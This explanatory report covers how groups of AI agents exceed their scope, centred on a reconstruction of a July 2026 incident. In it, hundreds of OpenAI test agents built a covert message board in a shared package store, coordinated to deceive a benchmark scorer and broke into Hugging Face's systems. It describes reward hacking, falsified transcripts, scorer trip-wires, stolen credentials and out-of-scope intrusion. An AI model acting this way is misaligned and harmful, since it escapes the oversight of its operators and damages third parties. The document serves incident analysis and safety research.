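# How groups of AI agents behave when some of them go beyond their assigned scope

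## Agents, scope and shared environments

An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to pursue a task. Companies run thousands of these agents, and agents running at the same time often share a service, such as a file store, a code repository or a source of software packages. In July 2026, several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages through such a service and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Anyone who runs many agents may one day have to work out which agents took part in a similar incident and why. Doing so requires a few terms, most of which were in use before the July 2026 incident.

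### From model to agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program around it carries out what the text calls for and feeds the result back in. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle. The model receives an input and produces a decision, which may call a tool to run code or query a database. The tool's output returns to the model as new information, and the cycle repeats. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also includes memory as a component, since an agent that works for hours needs a record of what it has already tried.

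Engineers call the program around a model the harness. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a pair, A = (M, H), of a model and a harness. Each running instance counts separately, so two copies of one model working on two tasks are two agents. An agent's transcript is the record of its actions and tool results. It may also include the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

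*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for the person, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts, but *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, uses the word for the agents themselves.

### Why laboratories run thousands at once

Training a model costs far more than copying it, so laboratories can spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances, as Hammond and colleagues point out. Laboratories run these copies for customers and for their own training and testing, which both require repeated runs.

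In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Even a small experiment takes many attempts. Hu and colleagues trained four small models on 1,461 programming problems for 500 steps each, using a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Testing can also take many attempts. ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI ran several models on it, allowing different amounts of reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the runs that began on July 8 launched tens of thousands of agents.

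Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it switches off certain safeguards in such tests to find out the most a model can do. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it also means that a laboratory runs large numbers of its least restrained agents side by side.

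### Scorers and reward hacking

People cannot mark tens of thousands of attempts by hand, so a program called the scorer decides whether an agent has passed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual method for coding tasks, which starts from a real bug in a public software project. The task's developers restore the project to a point before the repair, give the agent the bug report, and then run hidden tests on whatever the agent delivers. The tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. A pass is therefore taken to mean that the agent fixed the bug, although the test result can be wrong about this.

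Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. If this happens during training, training reinforces the trick just as it would a real solution. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved the finished repair from a project's version history or copied a working version from another folder. OpenAI found a more troubling case in its own training runs. An agent told to recreate a software library it was not supposed to see gained access to the original, submitted a copy, and was rewarded for it.

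Detecting a hack is harder than it sounds, because a pass looks the same either way. Hu and colleagues used two scorers, a lenient one that submitted code could interfere with and a strict one that ran the solution in isolation and compared its answers. They confirmed a hack only when three things held together:

RH = 1 if and only if D ≠ ∅, E(lenient) = 1 and E(strict) = 0

where D is the set of known tricks that a detector finds in the code. A trick in the code proves little by itself, since it may never have run, and a strict failure can have an innocent cause. The rule is conservative and misses any trick outside the detector's list, such as writing the expected answers straight into the program.

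Reinforcement learning seems to make reward hacking more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two sibling models from DeepSeek on identical tasks and finds a substantially higher rate of hacking in the one shaped by reinforcement learning. Faulty tasks also add to the pressure to hack. Benchmarks sometimes contain tasks that no agent can solve in the permitted way, usually because of an unnoticed error, so an agent can pass them only by unintended means. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, though some of those may be very hard rather than impossible.

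### Scope and permission

Suppose a software team asks a coding agent to fix a bug and propose the change for review. The agent's credentials give it access to both the code repository and the system that releases new versions to customers, because somebody once set up a single account for both. The agent writes the fix, finds the review queue slow, and releases the new version itself. It does this without bypassing any access controls, but nobody had asked it to release anything.

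An agent's scope is what its principal has authorised it to do, which is often much narrower than its permissions, or what the systems technically let it do. Any action outside that scope is out-of-scope activity, whether or not the agent's permissions allow it and whether or not the agent recognises it. Yang and colleagues frame the security question as whether an action stays within the authority, purpose, resource and scope that somebody originally allowed. The gap between permissions and scope widens in groups of agents, because agents pass on permissions when they delegate work. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a scenario in which an agent assigned to check results starts carrying out tasks simply because it has inherited the permissions to do so.

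The release example closely resembles a real case. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials for a package store so that they could install software. In May 2026, agents used those credentials to leave one another notes, without exploiting a vulnerability. An access log would show valid logins, so a reviewer would need to know what the credentials were for to see anything wrong.

An agent's scope is seldom written down in full, and reasonable people can disagree about where it ends. OpenAI concedes that developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training. A reviewer therefore has to decide separately whether the principal had authorised the act and whether the agent had reason to know that the act was unauthorised.

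### How a service becomes a channel

Agents can communicate whenever one can write something, even a name, that another can read. For example, two agents might run in separate sandboxes with no connection between them, but share access to a package store where each can create folders and list the existing ones. The first agent could create a folder whose name is a question. The second could list the folders, read the name, and create another folder whose name is the answer. The agents would then be exchanging messages through the store, even though its designers provided no messaging.

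Any system with that property is a shared environment, whatever its purpose. OpenAI's store was Artifactory. METR reports that agents could post messages there with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As far as METR understands, Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate. Agents could see traces of other agents' installations before any of them had tried to communicate.

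Agents may start a channel like this without meaning to. In past training records, OpenAI found agents that had written notes into shared infrastructure to aid their own memory or to test how a system behaved. Other agents found the notes and sometimes inferred that they were sharing the environment. On May 12, one agent that was stuck without a database file left a note for others, asking whoever had the file to upload it.

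Stored messages also outlast the agents that wrote them. Yang and colleagues distinguish direct messages from what they call state propagation, in which information from one interaction is stored and affects a later one. A note in a package store can reach an agent created after the note's author finished work, so stopping the author does not prevent other agents from reading the note.

Communication among agents is not improper in itself. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the improvised habit grew out of that training. The explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own interpretation of its records.

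### Four patterns that look alike

An operator who sees five hundred agents doing the same forbidden thing can't tell from that alone how it came about. The agents may never have been in contact, they may have copied one another, or they may have divided up a job, which may or may not have been directed against somebody.

| Pattern | What produces it | What tells it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
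| Independent misbehaviour | The same model meets the same obstacle many times | (starting point) |
| Copying | An agent sees what another did and does likewise | The behaviour follows exposure and becomes rarer without the link |
| Divided work | Agents take on different parts of one job | Actions differ and fit together; some agents wait for others or use their results |
| Collusion | Agents coordinate against a principal or third party | The joint activity works against somebody's interests |

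When several agents exceed their scope in the same way, the starting assumption should be that they did so independently. Hammond and colleagues note that the choices of two systems can match through a common cause as well as through communication. Agents built on one model share its weaknesses, so five hundred copies that fail identically may reflect a single weakness. To test whether interaction contributes to an effect, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the same system with and without the interaction, to see whether the effect persists, changes in size or disappears. After an incident, an operator can rerun the tasks without the shared service, but the model, tasks and time limits have to stay the same, because changing them could also change the result.

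Copying is well documented in the laboratory. Hu and colleagues took a few programs from an agent that had learned to hack its scorer and gave them as reference material to coding agents that had no such training and were working on different tasks. With three references from one such source, 51.5% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote were confirmed hacks; with ten references the figure was 84.9%. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% throughout. Exposure alone therefore does not determine whether an agent copies, and an operator can infer little about one model from another's rate. In a real incident, where nobody controlled the exposure, the order of events and arbitrary details can help show whether one agent copied another. For example, if two agents make the same odd mistake in the same words, one probably read the other's output.

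METR found that some agents on the message board, as the improvised channel of July 2026 became known, assigned tasks to other agents, and that some recipients passed parts of the work further down. Some agents also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest. These are signs of divided work rather than copying, because an agent that only imitates a successful trick has no reason to run such experiments.

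Collusion poses a different difficulty, because the word describes whom the coordination is against, and no mechanical trace is unique to it. Hammond and colleagues observe that it has no universal definition. Most accounts involve secrecy, and many distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Their example of tacit collusion is the German petrol market, where the adoption of price-setting algorithms raised margins by 9% in markets with competition and by 28% in markets with two sellers. It is doubtful that a pricing program can intend anything, but customers still paid more. Requiring secrecy or intent would exclude such cases, so the broader test of coordination against the interests of a principal or third party is more useful.

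Judging whether coordination between agents is harmful requires knowing the principal's interests. Some agents on the message board worked together towards the intended solutions to their tasks, but this conflicted with the purpose of the evaluation, which was to measure what each could do alone. Cutting the link between agents does not help, because it leaves no coordination to judge. Yang and colleagues therefore ask for comparisons that preserve the relation between the agents. For instance, an experiment could keep the channel open and vary whether the joint plan harms the principal.

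A single agent can show several of these patterns in a day, so the labels describe actions better than they describe agents. Many of the agents in the July incident had begun looking for ways to cheat before they noticed that other agents were present.

### Where the concern came from

Researchers worried about groups of machines before language models existed. In 2006, Jeffrey Mogul wrote about failures that emerge only when computer systems interact, and in 2019 David Manheim catalogued ways several optimising systems can go wrong together. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda covered conflict between advanced AI systems, and researchers in a field called cooperative AI studied how to help machines and people work together. Economists had also shown in simulations that pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being instructed to.

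In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues combined these ideas in a classification of failures based on the agents' goals and the behavior people want from them: miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to cooperate; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate but should not. They also criticized developers for testing AI systems in isolation when the systems will soon interact. Six months later, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt reviewed the threat guide for multi-agent systems from OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used security guidance. They found that the guide only partly covered collusion among agents and omitted emergent covert coordination.

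By 2026 the literature was large, but most of it assumed an attacker. In the framework of Yang and colleagues, every path to harm begins with an adversary, who may be outside the system, use it, control some of its agents or run its infrastructure. Hu and colleagues note that earlier work on how bad behaviour spreads between agents also starts with content that an attacker supplies. The July 2026 incident did not start with an attacker. It involved OpenAI's own agents, and the company calls it the first known case of a collective of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

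## Reconstructing a case: the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have each published an account of the July 2026 attack, based on different evidence. OpenAI had the logs of its own systems, and Hugging Face had the logs of the systems that the agents broke into. METR had what the agents wrote. Two of its employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board.

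METR gives the fullest account of how the agents dealt with one another, but many of its details are estimates. The transcripts didn't record times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from points where an agent saw the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that took part in the attack, did most of the transcript reading. OpenAI also used METR's findings in its own report, so Hugging Face's logs are a more independent check than agreement between METR and OpenAI.

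### The test

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program running on a separate server and names one vulnerability in it. The agent must use that vulnerability to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions prohibit every other route and include a warning that an agent that takes one will fail. Some of the named vulnerabilities are real bugs that give an attacker nothing useful, and these are hard to identify in advance. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit as instructed.

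OpenAI's results don't fit that estimate easily, because the 198 tasks that none of its models solved make up only 22% of the benchmark. Either the developers' estimate is too high or some of the correct answers came from agents that got the flag in a forbidden way. Yet OpenAI found that the unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI started the runs on July 7, just after rebuilding Artifactory, its package store, which agents had overloaded. The rebuild erased the notes that earlier agents had left there. Over the next few days, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in batches, and each agent ran in its own sandbox. Their budgets, meaning the amount of work each could do before its run ended, varied widely, and some were enough for several days.

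About 95% of the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, the internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the internal research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that its training encouraged persistence and collaboration with other agents.

### A request for help

The isolation failed early. OpenAI's table of events shows an agent reaching a public bug-tracking site at 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC). By about 17:00 that day, some agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory.

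The main message board began separately, with an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. This agent had found that it could create folders in Artifactory and made several to see whether they would help it cheat. Seven hours later it concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the bug that the agent had to use. By then it had also noticed other agents using the same store. At about 23:00 it created a folder and used the folder's name to ask for ideas.

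OpenAI dates the first entry on the board to 16:01, seven hours before the first message in METR's account. The gap matches the seven hours between PHASEONE10841's first folder and its request for help. OpenAI probably counted the first test folder, while METR counted the first folder that the agent meant others to read.

Other agents quickly found the request and worked out how to answer it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had started the exchange, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

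The agents began each message with "zz" because their usual listing tool sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. Investigators also used the prefix to pick out about 1.2 million entries from some 20 million files and folders. Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit into folder names. The reassembled entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files, which METR attributes to roughly 1,200 agents.

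Many of the early messages were about solving tasks in the intended way, but by July 10 most were about deceiving the scorer.

### A check that was not in use

Within an hour of the first message, an agent called c03220 suggested that ExploitGym generated its flags in a predictable way. Another agent, V8SAME, later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed the prediction. Agents on the board could now work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

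As far as METR understands, OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so an agent could have submitted the predicted flag and received full marks. But the agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a model would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the named vulnerability. They called this imagined scorer "causal" because it would look at how an agent got its answer.

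The belief was reasonable, since the task instructions contained the same warning. It was also hard to correct. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent that passed with a predicted flag could not tell the others. Agents also passed the belief on as established fact. For example, when PHASEONE10841 handed its work to another agent, it reported that the scorer was strictly causal.

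The agents also developed a vocabulary based on the mistake. They called an agent "poisoned" if the predicted flag had already appeared in its transcript, because the scorer they imagined would search for the flag's first appearance and find that it came from the wrong place. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task.

An agent with an impossible task therefore thought it had to make it look as if it had obtained its flag honestly. A poisoned agent thought it also had to remove the evidence that it had seen the flag before. Neither was necessary, but the group worked mostly on these two problems from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face.

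### How the group organised itself

On the morning of July 9, about ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board as PHASEONE[big]. (The brackets replace a part of the name that OpenAI removed.) It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent should take over the research and posted its notes as an encoded file for the new agent to use. The work could now continue after its first organiser's run ended.

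PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator, an agent that assigns work to others although no principal has given it that role. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. It pursued three approaches: replacing the target programs with versions exploitable through the named vulnerabilities, tampering with the records of what agents had done, and tampering with the grading.

PHASEONE[big] was influential, but most assignments came from others, and no single agent commanded the board. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 and about 5% on July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents, so the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

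One of its projects shows how the agents divided the work. They wanted to watch the scorer run, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. An agent called 49903 realised that an agent could leave behind a small program that would post a message to the board when the scorer started. The group called this a trip-wire. Several agents tried it on July 9. Some set off their own trip-wires by accident and apologised on the board for the false alarm. A few got a real signal, but it showed only that something had read the flag.

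Interest then faded until PHASEONE[big] appointed a series of owners for the project. It told them to recruit agents that were close to the end of their budgets and would risk their own tasks on an experiment. The attempts on July 10 seem to have failed. Early on July 11, two days after the group started trying, a recruit called URI23816B sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer, with technical help from at least half a dozen others.

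The board's conventions developed as its traffic grew. METR counted how often agents used each of several conventions up to July 13. A message can appear in more than one row.

| Type of message | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to a named agent | Getting a reply or help from one agent | 24,778 |
| Mailbox | Collecting messages for one agent or topic | 19,504 |
| Coordination | Settling who acts and when | 3,810 |
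| Automated log | Recording when agents' machines restarted | 1,547 |
| Signed | Showing which agent wrote a message | 429 |
| Trip-wire | Reporting on the scorer after a run had ended | 351 |

Agents created mailboxes because the board had become crowded. By the evening of July 9, listing its top level returned 14 megabytes of text. One agent created a folder for its own incoming messages and announced it, but nobody posted there. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created a similar folder and told others how to use it. This time the convention caught on. Later on July 10, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and copied the arrangement, and its own mailbox went on to collect 124 entries.

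Other conventions protected shared items, such as files. An owner was responsible for a shared item. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block an action another agent had proposed. These conventions could work well. In one case, a program that a team had placed in the store disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore the program, because the team had agreed that only the owner would write to that location. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed the action. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

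The same procedure could also fail to give other agents a real say. Another agent announced a higher-stakes plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but it allowed only about 40 seconds for an answer. Agents saw new messages only when they looked at the board, and most were busy with something else. Nobody replied in time, and the agent took the silence as permission. Other agents ignored HOLD messages. In one case, an agent found that somebody had overwritten a shared code repository despite its HOLD, so a job it had prepared would now run the wrong code.

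Any agent could post under any name, which was a further weakness. On the morning of July 13, an agent reported that it had mixed up two names and set off an action while posting under the wrong one. CDA23, one of the coordinating agents that day, then began signing its messages cryptographically and published a key that others could use to check whether later messages came from the same agent. At least 19 agents had published keys by the end of the day, but at least one other agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature showed only that the sender was the same agent as before, and did not give that agent authority to issue orders.

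The agents were poor at judging evidence about their surroundings. Their machines sometimes restarted without warning, and agents on the board wanted to predict the restarts because one might load a replacement target program. Early on, an agent volunteered to force a restart and never returned, and within minutes others were telling everyone not to repeat the experiment. Later, an agent predicted the time of the next restart from very little data. The prediction was wrong, and others quickly said so. After two large waves of restarts around midnight on July 11, another agent predicted a third after the same interval and persuaded several agents to hurry their plans, but no restart came at that time. An agent called NEWSIG eventually built an automatic log of restarts, which was more useful than the guesses.

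METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was when it selected and summarised such episodes. The messages leave little doubt that the conventions existed, but it is much less certain how often agents obeyed them.

### The turn to Hugging Face

Interest in Hugging Face began at about 08:00 on July 9, when PHASEONE10841 noticed that the site hosted a dataset of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Access required the owner's approval, so the agent asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

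That same morning, agents broke into a CyberGym application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on a rented machine. The agents already had some internet access through Artifactory, but the machine made that access much easier to use and later became their base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

At about 09:40 on July 10, agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. METR says there were two credentials, while OpenAI's table of events lists 14. OpenAI's number is probably more reliable, because METR added some details of this episode after leaving OpenAI's offices, when it could no longer check them against the transcripts.

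The credentials did not give the agents access to everything. For the rest of the day, agents tried to create accounts, asked for access to private datasets, and looked for ways around Hugging Face's blocks on automated visitors. A few requests succeeded. OpenAI has seen no sign that any agent created an account.

At 04:38 the next morning, July 11, a dataset that 38148c had prepared caused a Hugging Face server to return some of its internal data, including credentials for the company's production systems. The two accounts agree on the time of this breakthrough to within minutes. By 05:04 those credentials were on the board. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it. A third agent, MARB051, dropped its earlier project, posted an alert and set aside a place on the board for work on Hugging Face.

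Agents working on other projects began to join the attack, with the largest number switching around noon. At 16:07, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own command on a Hugging Face server, the first agent known to have done so. It became one of the main coordinators, along with an agent called LILY. The two divided the attack into parts, which the agents called "lanes", and assigned other agents to them. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

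OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one underlying machine, and gained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines that a single system manages. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server process to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

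The accounts differ more on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* likewise says they broke in to steal answer keys. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and hoped to find out from records of other ExploitGym runs.

METR's explanation fits the earlier events better. The agents could already predict every flag, so a list of flags would have added little, and an impossible task has no honest solution to steal. The two explanations overlap, though, because a record of an earlier run might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. PHASEONE[big] also thought that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the servers that held the test targets, which would have let the group replace the targets. It assigned agents to look for a connection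 and seems to have lost interest when they found none.

### The end of the runs

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including JAN183411. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. METR does not know why, but it suspects that something external ended the runs, since so many agents stopped together and none had mentioned a shared deadline.

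Activity on the board fell sharply, but the attack continued. OpenAI's table of events lists several serious thefts after this point. On July 12, agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file, and shortly after midnight on July 13 they copied Hugging Face source code.

Hugging Face's own reconstruction shows a similar pattern. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak at 7,677 on July 11, drop to 3,892 on July 12, and end at 1,130 on July 13. These figures include actions outside Hugging Face, because the company worked partly from logs on an outside machine that the agents used, and the first two days cover preparation. They still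 show that many actions took place after the main coordinators had gone.

On July 13, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents and asked Modal to close off the compromised machine. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One thought a service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted a note telling the others that its line of work could no longer continue.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents had carried out the attack. In its disclosure, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", which was correct but did not indicate that hundreds of separate agents were involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

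OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. By then, agents were also breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after finding that its attacker had taken them. Simon Willison, a programmer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk on the incident, points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI made the connection public on July 21.

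### What the group achieved

METR believes the group achieved several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. The trip-wires are the clearest example. An agent that has stopped cannot read messages from its own trip-wire, so another agent had to receive them.

The replacement programs are a less certain example. For many targets, agents built versions that could be broken using the named vulnerabilities, and they got Artifactory to store one of these under the name of a trusted program. OpenAI confirms the substitution but found no evidence that any test ran the replacement. The group also maintained shared tools for reaching the internet, and on July 13 it gained administrator access to Artifactory. Agents also falsified parts of some transcripts, although METR found only small-scale trials of this.

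It is hard to say how much of this required cooperation. METR did not test what one agent could do in the same time, and it could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The number of agents alone explains some of the success, since when hundreds search for exposed credentials, one may well find some even if they never communicate. The board let other agents use such a find at once. In the attack on Hugging Face, 38148c opened the way, another agent confirmed it, and JAN183411 went further within half a day.

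Despite all this, the group never found a general way past the scorer in the period METR studied, which ended on July 13. Many runs stopped before the agents could submit anything, and METR did not look closely at what agents in the other runs submitted. Some may have given up and submitted the predicted flag, which would have passed.

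## Counting the agents that took part

METR estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Counting them from Hugging Face's logs would have been very hard, because many agents used the same stolen credentials and the same rented machine. OpenAI's own account gave no number, but the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the company called METR's figure accurate. This is weak confirmation, because METR based the figure on transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

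To turn a number like this into a participation rate, an investigator defines what counts as taking part, chooses the group of agents that could have taken part, collects the records, classifies them, and estimates the error. The choice of group matters most in this case. The same 700 agents are less than 7% of one possible group and 58% of another, and a narrower group gives a rate above 90%.

### What counts as taking part

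An agent's involvement with a shared channel can range from only seeing that messages exist to attacking somebody. The stages in between require different evidence.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Receives a listing that contains other agents' messages | Tool results in its transcript |
| Reading | Responds to a message or changes its plans | Reasoning or later actions that refer to the message |
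| Posting | Leaves a message or file | A tool call that matches an entry on the board |
| Helping | Supplies credentials, tools or information for the attack | The item itself, and its use by other agents |
| Acting on the target | Sends requests or commands to the target's systems | Tool calls, checked against the target's logs |

METR's figure of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, near the top of this table, comes from a text search. OpenAI collected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the name of the board's storage area followed by "zz", the prefix agents put on their messages. The search matched 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1,196 in all. It could also match an agent that listed the messages but never wrote one, so the figure is an upper estimate of how many agents posted.

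The figure of 700 combines the bottom two rows. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for agents that attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as looking online for exposed Hugging Face credentials. METR does not say how many of the 700 only helped or how many ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

This broad definition also makes the attack appear to start earlier. About 20% of the agents on the board already counted as participants before the breakthrough early on July 11, when a Hugging Face server first returned internal data. Counting only successful intrusions would put that share at zero. Ideally, an incident report would give both counts, the broad one to show how many agents were willing to contribute and the narrow one to assess damage.

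The 700 is also a cumulative count. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents joined steadily rather than all at once. Joining peaked between 08:00 and 09:00 on July 11, when about 100 agents first took part in the attack. Messages about the attack jumped around noon, when hundreds of agents made it their main project. An agent that tried one stolen credential and returned to its task counts the same as JAN183411, which helped run the operation for hours. METR acknowledges that some participants may have been involved only briefly.

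### Choosing the group to divide by

A participation rate needs a denominator, the group of agents that could have taken part. Three candidates give very different answers.

| Group | Size | Took part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least 10,000 | About 700 | At most 7% |
| Agents on the board at any time from July 8 to July 13 | About 1,200 | About 700 | 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | At least 480 | Over 90% |

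The first row is only an upper bound, because OpenAI redacted the number of agents it launched and METR could say only that there were "tens of thousands". If that means at least 10,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were at most 12% of the total. The plural suggests at least 20,000, which would halve both percentages.

The second and third rows differ largely because of timing. If at least 480 of the participants were among the group of 533, then at most 220 of the other 670 or so agents on the board took part, or about a third. Those 670 include agents whose runs ended before July 11 and agents that arrived shortly before or during the attack. METR found that the late arrivals joined very quickly, so most of the non-participants were probably agents whose runs had ended before they had much chance to join. The 58% figure is correct for everyone who used the board, but it understates how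 readily agents joined when they were present.

Which rate to quote depends on the purpose. The first row is the closest guide to how many of all the agents launched in another large test might end up in an attack. The third row is the better choice for describing how agents behave once the group around them turns to an attack. Headlines that give only "700 of 1,200" report a rate that measures something between these two.

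A single participation rate for all the agents seems to hide a large difference between the two models. METR estimates that 95% of the attackers were copies of the internal research model, which would mean that roughly 665 of that model's 1,074 agents on the board took part, or 62%. The remaining 5%, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, would be roughly 35 of 122, or 29%. The comparison is rough because METR's own summary applies the 5% to activity rather than agents, and the two models may have had different tasks, budgets and start times.

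### Why the agents on the board were unusual

Agents found the message board by exploring Artifactory, and some kinds of agent were much more likely to do that than others, so the agents on the board were not a random sample.

Task difficulty and reasoning budget both influenced whether agents took part. Judging from OpenAI's figures, a task its models had never solved came up on the board, on average, more than 40 times as often as one they had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed more reasoning, and some had budgets far larger than its customers can buy. A long run gave an agent more time to find the board and made it more likely to be still running when the attack began.

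Most of these agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they came across the board. The board's storage area also held about 18.8 million entries that were not messages. METR checked a sample of these and judged that over 90% were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the package store.

For this reason, nobody should apply the 90% rate to agents in general. The overall risk is the product of two probabilities:

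share that joined = share that found the board × share of finders that joined

With the figures above, that is at most 0.12 × 0.58, or 7%. If a company placed a similar board in plain view of all its agents, the first factor would rise to nearly one. The second would probably fall, because the readers would include agents with small budgets and solvable tasks, which would have less reason to want what the board offered. The July data can't show how far, because METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had touched the board. They contain very little about agents that looked for a shortcut but didn't find other agents, or about those that never looked.

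The agents that did find it also shared models and read one another's messages, so 1,200 of them provide less evidence than 1,200 independent trials would.

### Measuring how much the agents did

A head count doesn't measure effort, so METR also looked at what the agents were writing about. By the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The share was around 90% among messages that METR classed as very important.

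GPT-5.6 Sol scored a message's importance from 1 to 5 each time an agent read it, based on how much that agent changed what it was doing. The difference between 60% and 90% therefore suggests that agents kept posting about other projects, but those posts changed few plans. The measure favours whatever is popular, because once most agents are working on an attack, a message about it has more readers who can act on it.

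Neither share is precise. GPT-5.6 Terra, a related OpenAI model, sorted the messages by project using 56 categories. It worked from a reconstructed set of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages. That is well above the real number on the board, mainly because the set seems to have included messages that agents tried and failed to post. METR did this work at the last minute and did not check how much context the model had for each message, but still considers the set reasonably representative of the board's traffic.

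Another measure of involvement is how many agents were working to someone else's plan. Nine of the 30 sampled agents had received work from one coordinator, PHASEONE[big], though an agent can receive an assignment and ignore it. Most of PHASEONE[big]'s assignments also concerned the scorer rather than Hugging Face, so the 30% measures organisation across the whole board.

METR does not publish how many hours each agent spent on the attack or what share of the actions came from the busiest few. These would be the most useful figures, because if ten agents did most of the damage, an operator who could stop those ten would be in a much better position than one who faced 700 equal contributors.

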